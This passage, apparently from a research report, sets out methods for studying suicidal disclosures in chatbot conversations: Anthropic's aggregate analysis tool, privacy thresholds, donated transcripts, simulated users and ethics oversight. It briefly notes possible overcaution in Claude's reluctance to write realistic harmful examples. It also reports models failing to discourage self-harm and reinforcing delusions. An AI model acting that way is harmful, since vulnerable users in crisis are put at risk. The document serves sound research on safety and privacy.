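Most of these methods cannot show what happens after a chat ends. A person who closes the window may then call a helpline, go to sleep or come to harm, and the chat looks the same in each case.

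### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic analyzes conversations in aggregate with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version. The tool takes a random sample of conversations, and Claude answers the same questions about each one, such as what the user wanted help with. Some questions are open-ended, and others have fixed answers, such as yes or no. Claude is instructed to leave private details out of its answers.

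Software then tallies the fixed answers. It converts each open answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are similar. Claude reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description. A question about how to sleep after a divorce might end up in a group called "Advice on insomnia".

Next, the software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The account minimum prevents one person who writes often from forming a group alone. A model then removes any description that still contains private information. Anthropic's staff also read every description before outsiders receive any results.

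Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original chats contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After Claude summarised them, the share fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions contained any.

The tool put 94% of ordinary invented conversations in the right broad category, but only 84% of those about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was reluctant to write realistic examples. When people checked summaries of 200 real conversations, 96% were accurate. Most of the errors were in long chats on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Researchers studying disclosures should therefore check specifically whether each conversation contains one, rather than rely on a general summary to mention it.

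### Outside teams in the 2026 pilot

In spring 2026, three outside groups used the tool for their own research: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic (2026), each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford how they feel while using it, and METR how much time it saves programmers. None studied suicide, but a study of disclosures could follow the same procedure.

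Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes that procedure. Each team wrote its questions and tried them on WildChat, where it could compare Claude's answers with the chats themselves. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff approved the final questions. The company then ran the analysis on its own servers and gave the team the results, but not the conversations.

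The trial run would be less useful for a study of suicide, because WildChat's standard version leaves out flagged chats, so a team would have few disclosures to practise on. Even for the pilot's subjects, some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading groups when applied to Claude conversations, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody reads the chats. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

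Anthropic also edited or removed some group descriptions, affecting 4.28% of conversations in Stanford's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. It withheld descriptions of how users got around safeguards but shared most descriptions of what they tried to do, and it gave the teams a reason for each change. The same approach would be sensible for a study of disclosures.

The agreements let Anthropic review the teams' work only for user privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. The confidentiality review is the most likely to cause trouble in a study of suicide, because a company might consider its classifier's miss rate confidential. Researchers should have the agreement specify in advance that the miss rate is not confidential.

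Anthropic then asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. They had two weeks, a description of the risks Anthropic wanted to prevent, and $1,000 of Claude credit. They identified nobody, but they did link one group to a popular open-source software project. The test is good evidence that the pilot's results protected users, but weaker evidence that a study of disclosures would, because the groups would be smaller and the descriptions more personal.

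### What a minimum group size hides

Take an illustrative sample of 250,000 conversations, of which 0.1% contain a disclosure:

250,000 × 0.001 = 250 disclosures

If researchers divide these into ten topics, the average topic has 25. Suppose the software drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations. What researchers see then depends on how they divide the disclosures:

| Division of the 250 disclosures | What appears |
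|---|---|
| None | The total of 250 |
| Three broad themes of about 83 each | All three |
| Ten topics of 25 each | Nothing |
| Two topics of 70 and 55, and eight that share the other 125 | The two largest topics, with half the disclosures |

The last row could mislead readers more than an empty result would. If the two visible topics were divorce and job loss, a reader might conclude that these were the main reasons people disclosed, even though half the disclosures were about something else. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small into larger ones, so disclosures might appear under a title that does not mention suicide.

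With a minimum of 20, all ten equal topics would appear. But a description of 25 people who disclosed after a particular kind of loss in a particular line of work might let colleagues recognise one of them. Anthropic considers how sensitive the subject is when it judges how small a group can safely be. It worries much less about narrowing a group to 20 people who like swimming than to 20 people who want advice on ending a relationship. By that reasoning, suicidal disclosures need a high minimum, which hides more of them.

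A larger sample eases the conflict. With 700,000 conversations, the ten equal topics would average 70 disclosures each, and nearly all would meet a minimum of 50. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 with the models of the time, so 700,000 would have cost about $340. The checks by staff are a bigger obstacle, since Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding to run. After Imperial's test, Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially. With a minimum of 200, the same ten topics would need more than two million conversations.

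Researchers can also study the chatbot's replies instead of the conversation topics. If 200 of the 250 disclosures received a referral and 50 did not, both groups would be large enough to report. The referral rate would be 80%, give or take about five percentage points. If only 20 received no referral, the software would hide that group, but anyone who knew the total could work out its size by subtracting 230 from 250. Anthropic does not count such a subtraction as a breach of privacy unless it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organisation. This is sensible here, because the public needs to know how many people got no referral, and that number does not reveal who they were.

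All of this assumes Claude labels disclosures correctly. If it caught 95% of the 250 and wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 other conversations, it would report about 487 disclosures, just over half of them false. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to overstate problems, especially when a question requires Claude to name one in every conversation. It advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select conversations first. For disclosures, researchers should do both, and check Claude's labels on chats that people have agreed to let them read.

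The minimum does not always apply inside the company. In the safety investigations that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Anthropic switched it off and could link results to accounts, but only a few authorised staff had access. Their examples include spam and the resale of access to Claude, but not suicidal disclosures. A company may still be able to examine rare failures that it does not show to outside researchers.

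Anthropic Insights covers only conversations, so it cannot show what happened to anyone afterwards. Each study uses a new random sample, so researchers also cannot follow a person from one chat to the next. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before supporting research that followed people this way.

### Chats sent through a feedback button

Company staff can read a chat when a user sends it through a feedback button. They can see everything that led up to a bad reply and run the same conversation on a new model. Anthropic used such chats for its 2025 prefilling test.

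Chats collected through user feedback are a poor guide to how often replies fail, but they are more useful as a collection of difficult cases. Someone in crisis may not think to rate an answer, and someone who received a comforting but dangerous answer may see no reason to complain.

A user who sends a chat to the company probably means to report an answer, not to join a study of suicide. The company could ask separately, at a calmer moment, whether staff may use the chat in such a study. It could also ask whether the person contacted anyone, since otherwise it will usually learn what happened next only if the user mentions it in a later chat.

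### Transcripts that users donate

Donated chats let outside researchers read long conversations without a company's permission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studied 19 people whose chats contained 391,562 messages, with approval from a university ethics board. Users or their relatives shared the chats because they believed a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some uploaded them through a survey with only optional questions. Others gave them through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people harmed by AI, which had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the chats.

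The team used 589 extracts from 18 of these people to build *DelusionEval*, which replays the extracts to newer models and scores their replies. Software first replaced names and other identifying details. Eight researchers then read the extracts and removed what the software had missed. The main test uses extracts of no more than 20 messages, partly because the team could not reliably anonymise longer ones.

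When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding 350 earlier messages raised that rate to 41.1%. The researchers did not release the longer chats, so other teams cannot repeat the test on the same data. Anonymising the text may also have affected the results, because some of the invented names came with professional titles that looked odd in a casual chat and could have indicated to a model that it was being tested.

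Even a whole transcript leaves out parts of the product, such as ChatGPT's memory and system prompt. When the researchers replayed the extracts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, 50.3% of its new replies showed delusion-linked behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the originals. One reason for the drop is that the team had deliberately chosen bad conversations. But the replay also lacked the memory and system prompt, so the test may understate what users experienced.

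Donated chats can reveal more than other existing methods about what happened after the conversations. The researchers knew that one participant had died by suicide. Journalists had confirmed events described in some of the chats, and the team had interviewed many of the participants for another study. But the team had no medical records. Because everyone in the study had reported harm and there was no comparison group, the study cannot show that the chatbot caused what followed or how common such harm is.

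Other researchers can apply for the short extracts under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). Only approved staff trained in research on people may have access. Researchers may not pass the data on, try to identify or contact participants, or use it for policing, insurance or hiring. Stanford can end access immediately if someone breaks the rules. The agreement also forbids linking the extracts to other records if this could help identify someone, so researchers could not use health records to find out how participants fared.

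### Patterns for more realistic simulated users

According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from conversations in a set period, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic and to check how well those users and its automated judges worked.

This is a good compromise for testing because nobody outside the companies reads a disclosure, and Transluce can present the same simulated person to every model, which is impossible with real users. Transluce has also published a template of its agreements with the companies and a dataset, MHUsage, that describes how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Other teams can therefore use the patterns in the dataset and examine the terms on which Transluce worked.

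But a simulated user can only be as realistic as the patterns the companies measured. Those patterns might show that people usually write short messages late at night, but they would probably miss the private code that one Ash user invented for suicidal thoughts, because very few people write that way. The patterns also can't show what happened to the real users afterwards, and researchers can't follow up with a simulated user. Transluce's finding that newer models connect people to human support more often is therefore based only on the models' replies and doesn't show whether anyone got help.

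### Secure access and follow-up

The Center for Humane Technology describes several ways medicine already lets researchers use sensitive records without handing out copies. In the FDA's Sentinel System, which monitors drug safety, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers receive only answers to the questions they submit. UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers and is open to approved researchers from anywhere in the world.

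Anthropic's pilot resembles Sentinel, except that one company held all the data and chose the researchers. The Center proposes a shared system in which researchers could ask several AI companies the same question. This would help them study disclosures, since OpenAI and Anthropic now use different definitions and count different things. But the companies would have to agree to take part, and each might hesitate to reveal its failures if competitors did not reveal theirs.

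In a study like UK Biobank, volunteers would agree to share their chats with researchers over several months, answer regular questions about their health and, if they wished, link their medical records. Researchers would work inside a protected system and take out only results that staff had checked. Unlike the other methods, this would let researchers compare people who received a good referral with those who did not, and see who reached a clinician or later attempted suicide.

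Such a study would have to be large. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users have chats that indicate suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, 500,000 volunteers would include about 750 such people each week, and 5,000 would include seven or eight. Volunteers might also differ from people who confide only in a chatbot because they want nobody else to know. And people who received a good referral may already have been in less danger, so researchers would need to measure their risk at the start. Still, this is the most promising way to find out whether referrals work outside the chat.

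### Yearly reports

Companies can decline to take part in any of these studies, but California will require them to file yearly reports. Outsiders will be able to use the reports to track the number of crisis referrals from year to year, but not to learn whether the replies were good or what people did next.

Regulators could make the figure more useful by publishing it beside the number of active users and by asking helplines how many callers say a chatbot referred them. Helpline totals could show whether people act on referrals at all, though not what happened to a particular person.

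### What an ethics board should check

An ethics board should first ask whether people know what they are agreeing to. Someone who donates a chat should be able to choose separately whether researchers may analyse it, share it with other teams, quote it or contact the donor later. They should also know the deadline for withdrawing it. Chats donated by relatives of someone who has died need more care, because that person cannot consent and may have told the chatbot things they deliberately kept from their family.

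The board should also ask for a plan to help participants who are currently in danger. People may donate chats while they are still suicidal, so a clinician should look at new donations soon after they arrive. The team also needs a way to reach people who donated through an intermediary such as the Human Line Project. Stanford's agreement requires researchers to report privacy problems promptly, but does not cover what to do if an extract suggests that a participant is still at risk. Since it also forbids researchers to contact participants, it should include an instruction to alert the original team.

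For aggregate analysis, the board should instead ask for recent test results for the product's live safeguards and the name of the person who must act if the study finds that the chatbot is failing a group of users.

Tamkin and colleagues built an automated tool partly to spare human reviewers distress. Automation does not remove that burden completely, because someone still has to check the labels. To test the tool's summaries, the researchers read 200 conversations, half of which a safety system had flagged as potentially harmful. A board should require limits on how long annotators read such material each day, the right to skip a chat without giving a reason, and access to a counsellor who does not report to their manager. Contractors should have the same protection as employees.

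Limits on publication should cover more than names and quotations. Stanford forbids publishing excerpts in ways that materially increase the risk of identifying someone, and a close paraphrase can also increase that risk if it keeps an unusual combination of facts. Researchers should leave out methods of suicide and self-harm, combine small groups, and have someone outside the team try to identify people from the draft. The board should also see any agreement with the company, so that limits meant to protect users are not used to justify withholding how often the chatbot failed them.
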